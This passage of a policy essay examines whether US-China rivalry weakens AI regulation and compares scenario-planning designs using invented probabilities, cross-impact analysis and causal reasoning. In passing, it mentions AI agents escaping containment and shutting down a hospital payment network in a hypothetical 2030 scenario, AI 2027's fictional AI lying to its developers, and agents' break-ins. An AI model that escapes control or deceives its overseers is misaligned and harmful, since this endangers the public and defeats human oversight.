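Some Chinese officials also treat rivalry as a reason for more supervision. In September 2026 the CAC published an official's article that called AI a new arena of great-power rivalry, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). The official accused certain countries of using national security as a pretext to restrict access to technology, and called for stronger oversight of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure at home. This reasoning is close to that of Americans who want stronger rules for the sake of security, though a single article doesn't establish Chinese policy.

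Beijing has also tightened its trade rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its export control list, and required exporters to register them immediately (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses the draft). Like the American chip controls, these aren't domestic AI rules.

### What Chinese state media say about the American debate

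In September 2026, Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, reported on the American argument over slowing down AI development. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University makes the claim that rivalry causes weak rules, saying that Washington's worry about China catching up "is increasingly shaping US AI policy" and pushing safety aside. Two days later, the article by Qi quoted Li Yong, a trade researcher, who called the technology leaders' proposal to slow down a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them a decisive lead. Other experts in the same article thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China.

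These comments are poor evidence of why American politicians act as they do. The people quoted have no special access to Washington, and a party newspaper has good reason to choose critics of the United States. Neither article discusses whether competition has weakened China's own rules. Chen describes Chinese regulation as keeping pace with the industry and quotes an analyst who says the United States will not constrain China's progress.

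### Europe postpones some duties and enforces others

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

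The Omnibus didn't postpone enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. The Act's transparency duties took effect the same day, as Mills reports.

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, its main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready and that some member states had been slow to appoint supervisory authorities. The Commission argued that applying the duties anyway would raise costs and hold back innovation. It also wanted simpler rules to make European companies more competitive. That aim was already in its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, which Abiri cites for its commitment to making Europe a global leader in AI.

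Economic competitiveness is a different concern from military rivalry. European companies would have to compete with American ones even if China had no AI industry, so the Commission could have had the same economic reasons for the Omnibus without a hostile power. The AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so military rivalry gives the EU little reason to loosen it.

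The choice of which duties to relax supports the same conclusion. European governments gave relief to the many ordinary businesses that build or use high-risk systems. If they had mainly feared losing a race to build the most powerful AI, one would expect them to have relaxed the rules on general-purpose models first. However, American companies make most of the leading general-purpose models available in Europe, so enforcing those rules burdens European developers relatively little. Europe might have been more lenient if it had several frontier developers of its own.

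Rivalry between the United States and China could still have affected Europe indirectly. Abiri reports that the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate, and Vance made much of the same case in Paris nine months before the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. That timing is consistent with American influence, but the missing standards would have been a sufficient reason for the delay on their own. If the EU postpones the duties again once the standards exist, the missing standards will look like a much weaker explanation.

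### Different fears, different rules

Rivalry seems able to loosen some rules but not others, depending on what else a government fears. The Chinese government worries about falling behind the United States, but at least as much about losing control of public debate. It relaxed its requirements on data accuracy, deadlines and the licensing of harmless services, but kept its limits on political speech. An American president who has no comparable fear of chatbots has less reason to keep any particular regulatory requirement.

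This explanation is almost too flexible, because one can always say afterwards that a government feared whatever it chose to regulate. It is more useful if it makes predictions. For example, if tighter American chip controls put Chinese developers under more pressure, Beijing should relax its rules on copyright or training data before its rules on political content. Relaxing the political rules first would be evidence against the explanation.

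China and the EU also differ from the United States in many ways besides their rivalries. The Communist Party faces no competitive elections or independent courts, and it can quietly soften a law by telling officials not to enforce it. The EU has 27 member states, no army of its own and few frontier developers, and any of these differences might explain the EU's rules. China has both intense rivalry and strict AI rules, so the two can occur together. This doesn't show that rivalry had no effect there, because China's rules might have been even stricter without it.

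The changes between China's two 2023 texts are better evidence in one respect. The same government revised all the clauses within three months while facing the same rival, so differences between countries can't explain why it dropped some and kept others. But the rivalry hardly changed during those months, so the revisions can't show how many of the dropped clauses would have survived if the rivalry had been weaker.

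## One scenario axis, two axes or a causal link

Nobody has measured how far rivalry weakens domestic AI rules, but people who write AI scenarios still have to choose how to relate the two factors. They have three main options. A merged axis treats rivalry and rules as one factor, which runs from a hostile world with weak rules to a calm world with strong ones. Independent axes let each factor vary separately. A causal link keeps the factors separate but makes the probability of weak rules depend on how intense the rivalry is.

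To see how much the choice matters, suppose a team is writing scenarios about the United States in 2030. It gives high rivalry with China a probability of 0.7, and weak American rules a probability of 0.7 if rivalry is high and 0.4 if it is low. These numbers are invented.

With a causal link, the probability of both high rivalry and weak rules is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The team calculates the probabilities of the other three combinations the same way, which gives weak rules a total probability of 0.61. With independent axes, the team keeps the totals of 0.7 for high rivalry and 0.61 for weak rules, but multiplies them as if neither affected the other. The merged axis can represent only two of the four combinations.

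| Future in 2030 | Causal link | Independent axes | Merged axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry, weak rules | 0.49 | 0.427 | 0.49 |
| High rivalry, strong rules | 0.21 | 0.273 | Missing |
| Low rivalry, weak rules | 0.12 | 0.183 | Missing |
| Low rivalry, strong rules | 0.18 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

### Why a writer might merge the two

Many scenario planners use a two-by-two matrix, in which two axes define four futures. Former Royal Dutch Shell staff developed the approach in the 1980s for managers who were short of time and money. According to *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, researchers have called it the standard approach in scenario planning, and its apparent simplicity makes it attractive, but planners interpret it in quite different ways.

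The best argument for merging rivalry and domestic rules into one axis is that a two-by-two matrix has room for only two factors. Merging them frees the other axis for how capable AI becomes, which may matter more than rivalry or rules.

Merging also loses little information if the two factors nearly always move together. Suppose weak rules had a probability of 0.95 under high rivalry and 0.05 under low rivalry. The two ends of the merged axis would then have a combined probability of 0.95, and a team with twenty minutes to brief a minister could reasonably ignore the other two combinations.

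With the original numbers, though, the merged axis leaves out futures that the team gives a combined probability of 0.33. The team could hide the gap by scaling up the two remaining futures in proportion until they sum to 1. High rivalry with weak rules would then rise to 0.73, and the team would be telling its readers that weak rules have a probability of 0.73 when it believes the figure is 0.61.

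Writers can also merge separate factors into one axis without noticing. A United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guide to two-by-two scenarios gives the pace of AI adoption as an example of an axis, running from "rapid, equitable adoption" to "slow, uneven adoption". This combines speed with fairness, so a country where AI spreads quickly among the rich but hardly reaches anyone else has no place on the axis. An axis labelled "the AI race" could have the same problem, because the label could cover competition between governments, competition between companies and lax rules all at once.

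Some scenario writers have had to split an axis that combined two factors. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for policymakers and updates a set from 2023. The first set included AI's effect on jobs in the axis for how widely people use AI. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the Office gave job losses a separate axis to avoid confusing the two. One of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth, would have been hard to place on the old axis. It scores 4 out of 5 for adoption but only 2 for job losses, because companies use AI heavily but keep people involved in most tasks.

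### Why a writer might keep them independent

Independent axes for rivalry and regulation make a team consider every combination, including intense rivalry with strict rules. Someone who is sure that rivalry forces governments to weaken their rules would probably never think of describing that future. The team also doesn't need to settle whether rivalry causes weak regulation before it starts, which is an advantage when the evidence is this mixed.

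The Government Office for Science defines scenario axes as the most important uncertainties, which should also be independent of each other. Independence can mean that any position on one axis could occur with any position on the other. In the stricter statistical sense, it means that knowing where the world is on one axis gives no information about where it is on the other.

A two-by-two matrix needs only the looser kind of independence. Rivalry and rules have it, since China has combined intense rivalry with strict rules. They aren't statistically independent in the example, but this does no harm as long as the team treats the four boxes as possibilities to plan for and doesn't assign them probabilities. Insisting on statistical independence could even be a mistake, because a team that excluded every connected factor might be left with axes that hardly matter. UNDP advises teams to look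 at how their factors influence one another, and observes that factors with many such connections often have a high impact.

Treating the axes as statistically independent causes errors once somebody attaches probabilities to the boxes. In the example, each box's probability is off by 0.063, which makes low rivalry with strong rules seem about a third less likely than the team thinks it is. A reader who gave each of the four boxes a probability of a quarter would make larger errors. He would think high rivalry with weak rules about half as likely as the team does, and low rivalry with weak rules twice as likely.

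### Joining the two with a causal link

The causal design comes from cross-impact analysis, a forecasting method that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966. Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that they first used it in *Future*, a game for an aluminium company. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to find out how much more or less likely it made other events.

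In the full method, experts estimate the probability of each event and then answer a question about every pair: if this event occurs, what is the new probability of that one? The rule that connects their answers is simple. In the example,

P(weak) = P(high) × P(weak if high) + P(low) × P(weak if low)

= 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61.

This rule can expose contradictions. Suppose a team member gives high rivalry a probability of 0.7 and weak rules a probability of 0.61, then says that weak rules have a probability of 0.9 if rivalry is high. High rivalry with weak rules would then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, which is more than the 0.61 she gave to weak rules overall. Given her first two answers, the probability of weak rules if rivalry is high must be between about 0.44 and 0.87. The upper limit is 0.61 ÷ 0.7, and the lower limit follows because low rivalry could account for at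 most 0.3 of the 0.61. She has to change one of her answers, and Gordon considers what people learn by doing so one of the main benefits of the method.

The main drawback is that a study of *n* events needs *n*² − *n* judgements. Gordon reports that most studies include between 10 and 40 events, so experts would have to make between 90 and 1,560 judgements, and few people could answer 1,560 questions carefully. Rivalry and rules need only two judgements, one on how rivalry affects rules and one on how rules affect rivalry. For simplicity, the example assumes that rules don't affect rivalry.

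Putting probabilities on a causal link can also make guesses look like measurements. If half of the team puts the probability of weak rules under low rivalry at 0.6 and the other half puts it at 0.4, it is more honest to do the calculation twice, once with each figure. The link also has to be causal, because if a third factor produced both high rivalry and weak rules, ending the rivalry might not change the rules.

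Some versions of cross-impact analysis don't use probabilities. In one, described in the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or inhibits each state of the others, then look for stable futures. A future is stable if no factor is under pressure from the others to change.

Screening for stability can have the same weakness as the merged axis. If the analysts include only rivalry and rules, with high rivalry promoting weak rules and low rivalry promoting strong ones, only the two futures on the merged axis are stable. The analysts would then discard the same two combinations, after much more work. They could avoid this by including other pressures on the rules. Suppose high rivalry scores +1 for weak rules, but a series of serious AI accidents scores +2 for strong rules. High rivalry with strong rules is then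 stable. The analysts therefore need to include the other main influences on the rules, or the result will depend mostly on what they left out.

### If the rivalry ends

The three designs differ most in what they imply would happen if one factor changed. Suppose the United States and China settle their differences in 2028. With the causal link, the probability of weak American rules in 2030 falls from 0.61 to 0.40. With independent axes, it stays at 0.61, because rivalry has no effect on the rules in that design. With the merged axis, it falls to zero, because the only future without rivalry has strong rules.

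The team might also want to know what a partial thaw would do, or what would happen to the rivalry if Congress passed strong rules:

| Change | Probability to find | Causal link | Independent axes | Merged axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rivalry ends | Weak rules | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0 |
| High rivalry falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | Weak rules | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Congress passes strong rules | High rivalry | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

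The merged axis has no future in which a strict American law on AI testing coexists with rivalry with China. Anyone who uses the axis to test the effects of such a law is therefore making the absurd assumption, which few writers believe, that the rivalry would end if Congress passed it.

In the causal design, the probability of weak rules is 0.4 + 0.3 × P(high), where 0.3 is the difference between the probability of weak rules under high rivalry and under low rivalry. Using independent axes sets this difference to 0, and using a merged axis sets it to 1. The choice of design is therefore partly a claim about how strongly rivalry affects rules, and people who choose either of the simpler designs make one of the two most extreme claims, often without meaning to.

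The size of the gap matters for decisions. Suppose a foundation wants stricter AI rules in the United States and is considering funding talks between American and Chinese officials. If it uses a merged axis, it will conclude that ending the rivalry guarantees strong rules. If it uses independent axes, it will think the talks can't help. With the causal link, successful talks reduce the probability of weak rules by 0.21. That might well justify funding them, but the foundation would also need to campaign for the rules themselves, because two in five of the calm futures would still have weak ones.

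Learning that rules are strong is also different from making them strong. If someone from 2030 told the team only that America had strong AI rules, the team should lower its probability of high rivalry from 0.7 to about 0.54, since strong rules are more common in futures with low rivalry. But if Congress passes strong rules tomorrow in response to an accident, the team learns nothing about relations with China and should stay at 0.7. To distinguish these cases, the team needs to know that rivalry affects the rules, which a table of four probabilities doesn't show.

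### The two futures missing from a merged axis

High rivalry with strong rules has a probability of 0.21 in the example. That makes it more likely than low rivalry with strong rules, which has 0.18 and which the merged axis keeps. It might look like this:

It is 2030, and American and Chinese officials no longer talk to each other about AI. Washington has banned all sales of advanced chips to China, whose best models are four months behind. In 2028, agents that an American company was testing got into a hospital payment network and shut it down for nine days. For the first two days, the US government thought China had done it. Congress responded by requiring frontier developers to contain their agents, admit federal inspectors and report any escape within 24 hours, with heavy fines. Many of the keenest supporters of competing with China voted for the law, partly because it also made the companies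 protect their models from theft. Under the law, the developers are still racing as hard as ever.

A team that had planned only for the merged axis would be badly prepared for this future. Expecting hostility to bring deregulation, it might have advised a developer to cut its compliance staff just before the law passed. It would also have missed problems specific to this future, such as a shortage of inspectors with security clearances, or European regulators who can't read the inspection reports because they are secret.

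Low rivalry with weak rules has a probability of 0.12. In this version of 2030, the American and Chinese presidents meet twice a year, American companies sell chips openly in Shanghai, and officials from the two countries warn each other about dangerous incidents. Congress has stopped the states from regulating frontier models without replacing their laws. Lobbyists now rarely mention China, but their arguments about jobs and compliance costs work just as well. Three American developers release new models within weeks of one another, and each has cut its testing short because of competition from the other two. One of the models helps thieves empty thousands of pension accounts, and the victims' lawsuits are still undecided four years later.

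People who had supported better relations with China in the hope of getting safety laws would be disappointed. The government might even have fewer ways to restrain a reckless company. A president can use national security powers against a developer during an intense rivalry, as the Trump administration did when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, but would find that harder to justify once the rivalry had ended. Courts and insurers would have more influence over how careful developers are, and a scenario team would want to spend more time on them.

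### How published scenarios treat rivalry and rules

The Government Office for Science builds its scenarios from several uncertainties, rather than from one merged axis for rivalry and domestic rules or a separate axis for each. Its first set used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The Office checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The updated set uses six uncertainties, including global cooperation.

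At the low end of the cooperation axis, a contest to build the most powerful and militarised AI leads to fragmentation and conflict. At the high end, strategic competition continues and AI is still a military technology, but countries agree on shared standards for governing it. Moving up the axis therefore mostly adds international rules to the rivalry. The axis partly merges the strength of the rivalry with the level of agreement on standards, since a future in which the rivalry faded and nobody agreed on any standards would have no obvious place on it.

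None of the axes covers domestic rules. The Office leaves out anything the British government might do so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. That explains why British rules are missing, but not why American ones are, since British ministers have about as little influence over American rules as over relations between Washington and Beijing. A team writing for Congress would have good reason to leave American rules off the axes, because those would be the policies it wanted to test.

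The nearest thing to domestic rules is the security axis, which covers how well people can control AI systems and how much harm malicious users do. The five scenarios score as follows, from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Global cooperation | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 1 |

An annex to the scenarios explains how each uncertainty affects the others. Low cooperation probably reduces security, because a race can speed up dangerous work and encourage people to disregard precautions. But very poor security could frighten countries into cooperating. The Office therefore treats its axes as connected, even though axes should be independent under its own definition. One scenario, Transformation Economy, goes against the usual tendency by combining the lowest score for cooperation with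 a high score for security. The earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), had a sharper exception, with the highest possible score for safety and the lowest for cooperation.

In practice this is close to the causal design without the numbers. The Office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, so it can't say how much better cooperation would improve security. Transformation Economy is weak evidence that strict rules can coexist with intense rivalry. Its systems are fairly safe because of technical research, and its low cooperation score has more to do with other countries' dependence on American companies than with an arms race. Take-Off has the same cooperation score but describes a contest as tense as the Cold War.

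Britain's Department of Health and Social Care later adapted three of the scenarios and redefined the security axis as "whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness". This combines both sides of the race argument's trade-off in one axis. Rules that do nothing about risk and rules that prevent accidents but drive companies abroad would both count as failures, although a health minister would want to respond to them very differently.

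*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, tells a single story month by month instead of arranging scenarios along axes. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, keeps racing and one in which it slows down. OpenBrain is in "twin arms races" against China and against American competitors. When the story splits, its researchers have found that their AI has been lying to them, and China is only a few months behind. Both endings therefore start from high rivalry and differ in how the company and a few officials respond. The story can help readers think about the choices open to a country in a race, but it is much less useful for working out what would have happened to American AI rules if the race had ended earlier.

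The same group has also varied the competition between companies. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind in *AI 2027*, but in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two of them are one month behind. This makes the race inside the United States much closer without changing relations with China, and a merged "race" axis couldn't show the difference. The circle around *AI 2027* has since published Plan A, which describes the best future its writers can foresee, year by year to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests using it as a minimum standard. Readers can ask whether a politician who wants to gut safety regulation to compete with China has a vision of where that leads, and whether that vision is as good as Plan A's. A scenario like this sets a goal, so it doesn't need axes or probabilities.

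*AI 2027* also shows why one link from rivalry to rules may be too crude. When OpenBrain shows the government a powerful new model in February 2027, some people suggest nationalising the company. Advisers from the technology industry talk the president out of it, and he only adds security requirements to its defence contract. China steals the model anyway, and the White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. Rivalry makes the government stricter about theft, but it doesn't lead to any public law on how carefully OpenBrain must test its models. A scenario writer who expected real governments to behave like this could use two links, so that high rivalry makes security duties more likely and testing duties less likely.

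## Other causes, feedback and tests for the causal link

Even with separate links for security and testing duties, a scenario team can misjudge the effect of rivalry if something else causes both the rivalry and the weak rules. In the earlier example, the probability of weak rules was 0.7 under high rivalry and 0.4 under low rivalry. A common cause can produce this difference even when rivalry has very little effect on the rules. The team attributed the whole difference to rivalry, so it expected that ending the rivalry would cut the probability of weak rules from 0.61 to 0.40.

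### A government that produces both

Suppose some American governments like deregulation and also like confronting China. All the numbers here are invented. A deregulating government of this kind has a probability of 0.5. High rivalry has a probability of 0.9 under it and 0.5 under any other government. The deregulating government usually keeps rules weak whatever China does, with a probability of 0.85 under high rivalry and 0.80 under low rivalry. Under other governments the figures are 0.43 and 0.32. In 2,000 imagined futures, that gives:

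| Government | Rivalry | Futures | Futures with weak rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulating | High | 900 | 765 |
| Deregulating | Low | 100 | 80 |
| Other | High | 500 | 215 |
| Other | Low | 500 | 160 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,220 |

An observer who ignores the government column sees exactly what the team believed. Rules are weak in 980 of the 1,400 futures with high rivalry (0.7) and 240 of the 600 with low rivalry (0.4). Overall, 1,220 of the 2,000 futures have weak rules (0.61).

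If the rivalry ended in every future and the governments stayed the same, weak rules would occur in 80% of the 1,000 futures with a deregulating government (800) and 32% of the other 1,000 (320). That is 1,120 of the 2,000 futures, or a probability of 0.56. Ending the rivalry therefore lowers the probability of weak rules by 0.05, less than a quarter of the 0.21 that the team expected.

The team went wrong because low rivalry was mostly a sign of a government that doesn't deregulate. Only one in six low-rivalry futures has a deregulating government, compared with half of all futures.

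Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, explain the general point with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained. Someone who turns it on can't infer either. They write the deliberate action as *do*(sprinkler = on), and represent it by deleting the link from the season to the sprinkler. Ending the rivalry likewise deletes the link from the government to the rivalry, so the calculation weights each kind of government by how common it is overall:

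P(weak | *do*(low)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.56.

Merely observing low rivalry uses the weights found among low-rivalry futures instead:

P(weak | low) = 1/6 × 0.80 + 5/6 × 0.32 = 0.40.

Both answers are correct, but for different questions. If the team hears only that the rivalry has ended, it should put the probability of weak rules at 0.40, because the news also makes a deregulating government less likely. If it knows that the rivalry ended because Beijing's leadership changed, which had nothing to do with who governs in Washington, it should use 0.56. A foundation deciding whether to pay for talks with China also needs the 0.56 figure. On these numbers, replacing the deregulating government with the other kind would lower the probability much further, to about 0.38.

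*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the extreme case, in which a third factor fully determines two others. Either of the two then predicts the other perfectly, but changing one has no effect on the other. If national-security competition and weak regulation were related this way, a single axis combining them would fit the data perfectly but wrongly predict that easing competition would change regulation.

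### Whether the American government fits the example

The current American coalition has commercial and ideological reasons for light rules that don't depend on China. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* adds a religious reason that presumably doesn't depend on China either. Peter Thiel has claimed that strict AI regulation will help bring about the Antichrist.

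The other half of the example fits less well, because it isn't clear that this government makes the rivalry worse. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen in November 2026, a courtesy he had never shown a foreign leader. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington.

If a deregulating government calms the rivalry, the common cause can make the link look weaker than it is, or even reversed. If the two rivalry figures in the example are swapped, high rivalry has a probability of 0.5 under the deregulating government and 0.9 under others. Weak rules then appear in 58% of the high-rivalry futures and 72% of the low-rivalry ones, so an observer might conclude that rivalry strengthens rules. Yet under each kind of government, rivalry still makes weak rules more likely, and ending it would lower their probability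 from 0.62 to 0.56. A team that suspects a common cause therefore has to work out whether it raises or lowers the probability of each factor, rather than simply shrinking its estimate of the link.

### Dating the factors to allow for feedback

Rules may also affect rivalry, though the examples so far assume they don't. Light American rules might speed up American developers and alarm Beijing into spending more, which would give Washington another reason to keep its rules light. Chinese rules could be part of this feedback too, since Abiri finds policymakers and industry leaders in China also using the arms-race framing against regulation. But if Bessent is right that China negotiates because America leads, light rules that extended the lead might ease the rivalry.

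A diagram with arrows in both directions between rivalry and rules is hard to calculate with, because the team needs to know each one to work out the other. The simple method in Galles and Pearl requires an order in which each factor depends only on earlier ones. Giving each factor a date provides that order. Rivalry in 2027 affects the rules in 2028, which affect rivalry in 2029. Rivalry in 2027 also affects rivalry in 2029 directly, because hostility tends to last.

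Suppose, again with invented numbers, that America has one of the other governments throughout. The probability of high rivalry in 2029 is:

| | Weak rules in 2028 | Strong rules in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| High rivalry in 2027 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Low rivalry in 2027 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If Congress passes strong rules in 2028 while rivalry is high, the probability of high rivalry a year later falls from 0.85 to 0.70, an effect the undated design couldn't show.

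The full loop is much weaker. Ending the rivalry in 2027 lowers the probability of weak rules in 2028 from 0.43 to 0.32. Weak rules add 0.15 to the probability of rivalry in 2029, so the loop reduces that probability by 0.11 × 0.15, or less than 0.02. Ending the rivalry directly reduces it by 0.45. The loop is very weak because its strength is the product of two modest links, so the common description of feedback between rivalry and deregulation as a spiral overstates it. If the links were 0.6 and 0.5, the loop's effect would be 0.3, large enough to justify a separate scenario.

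Feedback also complicates the historical evidence. If weak rules in one year sharpen rivalry in the next, then in some of the years when both were present, the weak rules came first. *Directed Information* (2026), a mathematical study of cause and effect over time, shows that the average difference between observing a sequence of events and setting it deliberately equals the information flowing back into it from its supposed effects. A researcher should therefore compare each year's rules with the previous year's rivalry, and control for the rules already in place.

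### Conditions that could weaken or reverse the link

**A serious incident** could change both how likely weak rules are and how much rivalry matters. After previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking in early May 2026, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Later that month Trump postponed his order on measuring what advanced systems can do, citing the US lead over China. Fear of hacking had moved a deregulating government towards strict rules, and rivalry with China may have contributed to its retreat.

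A larger shock doesn't guarantee a law either. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), in late September, after the agents' break-ins, alarm about AI was unlikely to move Congress or Trump before the midterms, and the only measure Congress could plausibly pass by then concerned electricity costs. A team should therefore estimate the probability of an incident separately from the probability that rules follow. It also shouldn't assume that Congress will always respond as it did in 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the new House caucus on AI safety plans to investigate the causes of incidents and advise on the response.

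A serious incident could reverse the effect of rivalry on rules. During an intense rivalry, an escaped AI agent looks like a weakness in the country's defences, so China hawks might join the people who already wanted rules. In the common-cause example, weak rules have a probability of 0.64 if rivalry is high in every future and 0.56 if it is low in every future. Suppose those figures apply only if there is no serious incident, and that after one the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.40 respectively. Rivalry would then make weak rules less likely after an incident, and less likely on average if the probability of an incident were above about 0.62.

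In the diagram, the incident has its own date and probability, and an arrow runs from it to the rules. If Washington might blame China for the incident, the diagram also needs an arrow from the incident to rivalry, which makes the incident another common cause of rivalry and the rules.

**An election** can affect regulation by changing the government. The example's two kinds of government are too simple here. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that the Democrats won Congress in 2026 while Trump kept his veto. A third kind, divided government, is easy to add. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects bipartisan support to create openings for AI laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain. An election can also affect rivalry. Guo Shan, an economist at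 Hutong Research, told CNA that the midterms had left Trump less able to deliver what he had promised.

**The perceived gap**, meaning the lead that lawmakers think the United States has, lies on the causal path from rivalry to rules. Its effect may change direction as the lead shrinks. Rules seem more dangerous to lawmakers when the lead is narrow than when it is comfortable. If China were clearly ahead, some lawmakers would want to remove every remaining rule, but others might decide there was no lead left to protect. Classifying the perceived gap as comfortable, narrow or lost would capture this.

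Adding the gap could lead the team to count rivalry's effect twice. If rivalry affects the rules only by changing how lawmakers see the gap, the team should delete the direct arrow from rivalry to rules. When it calculates the effect of ending the rivalry, it should also let lawmakers' perception of the gap change, because holding that perception fixed would block the effect the team is trying to measure.

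### How to elicit the probabilities

Nobody can run an experiment on relations between the United States and China, so the probabilities have to come from people's judgements. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested a method of collecting such judgements. The study randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish one reef would have. Participants answered privately, discussed their group's answers and then answered again. Pooled answers were almost always closer to the actual outcomes than individual ones, and discussion improved both.

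A scenario team could adapt the method in an afternoon:

1. Define each factor so that two people would classify the same future in the same way. "Weak rules" might mean that on 1 January 2030 no federal law requires frontier developers to test their models or report incidents. "High rivalry" needs equal care. In the week that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls, so a measure based on summits and one based on trade restrictions would have moved in opposite directions.
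2. Draw the arrows before anyone mentions a number. For each pair of factors, ask what else could produce both.
3. Ask each person privately for a low figure, a high figure and a best guess for each probability. The common-cause example needs seven: one for the government, two for rivalry and four for the rules.
4. Word the questions about rules as interventions. For example: "Suppose that new leaders in Beijing end the rivalry in 2028, and that the American government is one that favours deregulation. How likely are weak rules in 2030?"
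5. Show everyone the answers, discuss the reasons for the largest differences, and let people revise their answers privately.
6. Average the final answers, then calculate the totals they imply. As in cross-impact analysis, a total that most members find absurd means that some answer needs changing.

Averaging works only if people agree on the causal diagram. If half the group thinks the government influences rivalry and the other half doesn't, the team should do the calculation for each diagram and report both results.

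Hemming and colleagues cite research in many fields showing that years of experience don't predict how accurate someone's estimates will be, so a group of famous China experts may do no better than a mixed group. The reef study is only moderate evidence that the method would work here, because researchers could soon measure the answers to its questions. If the rivalry continues, nobody will ever learn what American rules would have been in 2030 without it.

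### Observations that should change the probabilities

*CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems break down forecasting questions, uses "cruxes" to mean smaller questions whose answers should change a forecast. A good crux for the causal link is an event that would be likely if the link is strong and unlikely if it is weak, or the reverse.

Suppose there is a lasting thaw under a deregulating government, and a team initially considers a strong link and the common-cause example equally likely. The probability of weak rules after the thaw would be 0.40 under the strong link and 0.80 under the common-cause example. If strong rules follow, the probability of the strong link rises from 0.50 to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. If the rules stay weak, it falls to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.80), or about 0.33.

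Events have begun to resemble this test. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that two months after Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI, Trump was still warning at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. This should move the estimate slightly towards a weak link, but not nearly as far as 0.33, because the thaw was short and partial.

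Other events would also be informative:

| Observation | What to change |
|---|---|
| A Chinese model overtakes the best American one, and lawmakers who had backed a testing bill abandon it | Strengthen the link from rivalry to weak rules |
| After a long thaw, lobbyists stop mentioning China and win the same votes by citing costs | Weaken that link, as the pretext thesis predicts |
| A new government tightens the rules while rivalry stays high | Give more weight to the government |
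| Congress regulates soon after a serious incident, with China hawks voting in favour | Lower the probability of weak rules after an incident, especially under high rivalry |
| Beijing cites an American deregulation law when it speeds up its own AI programme | Strengthen the link from rules to later rivalry |

The team should write down in advance how far each event would move its estimates, since almost any outcome can seem to confirm a theory afterwards. The current US-China tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, which gives the team an early opportunity to do this. If the truce collapses, the team can check whether sponsors of pending AI bills withdraw their support and cite China as the reason.

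### Whether the extra structure gives false precision

Many scenario planners would object to this because they use scenarios to help people imagine unfamiliar futures and question their assumptions. People tend to stop imagining once they start calculating. A probability of 0.56 built from seven guesses also looks more reliable than any of the guesses, and a minister may remember the figure but forget where it came from.

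Specialists in AI risk share part of this worry. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They value Bayesian networks, the type of diagram used here, for making causes explicit and letting analysts update their estimates, but warn that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts. They also find purely qualitative scenarios hard to use for setting priorities or comparing policies.

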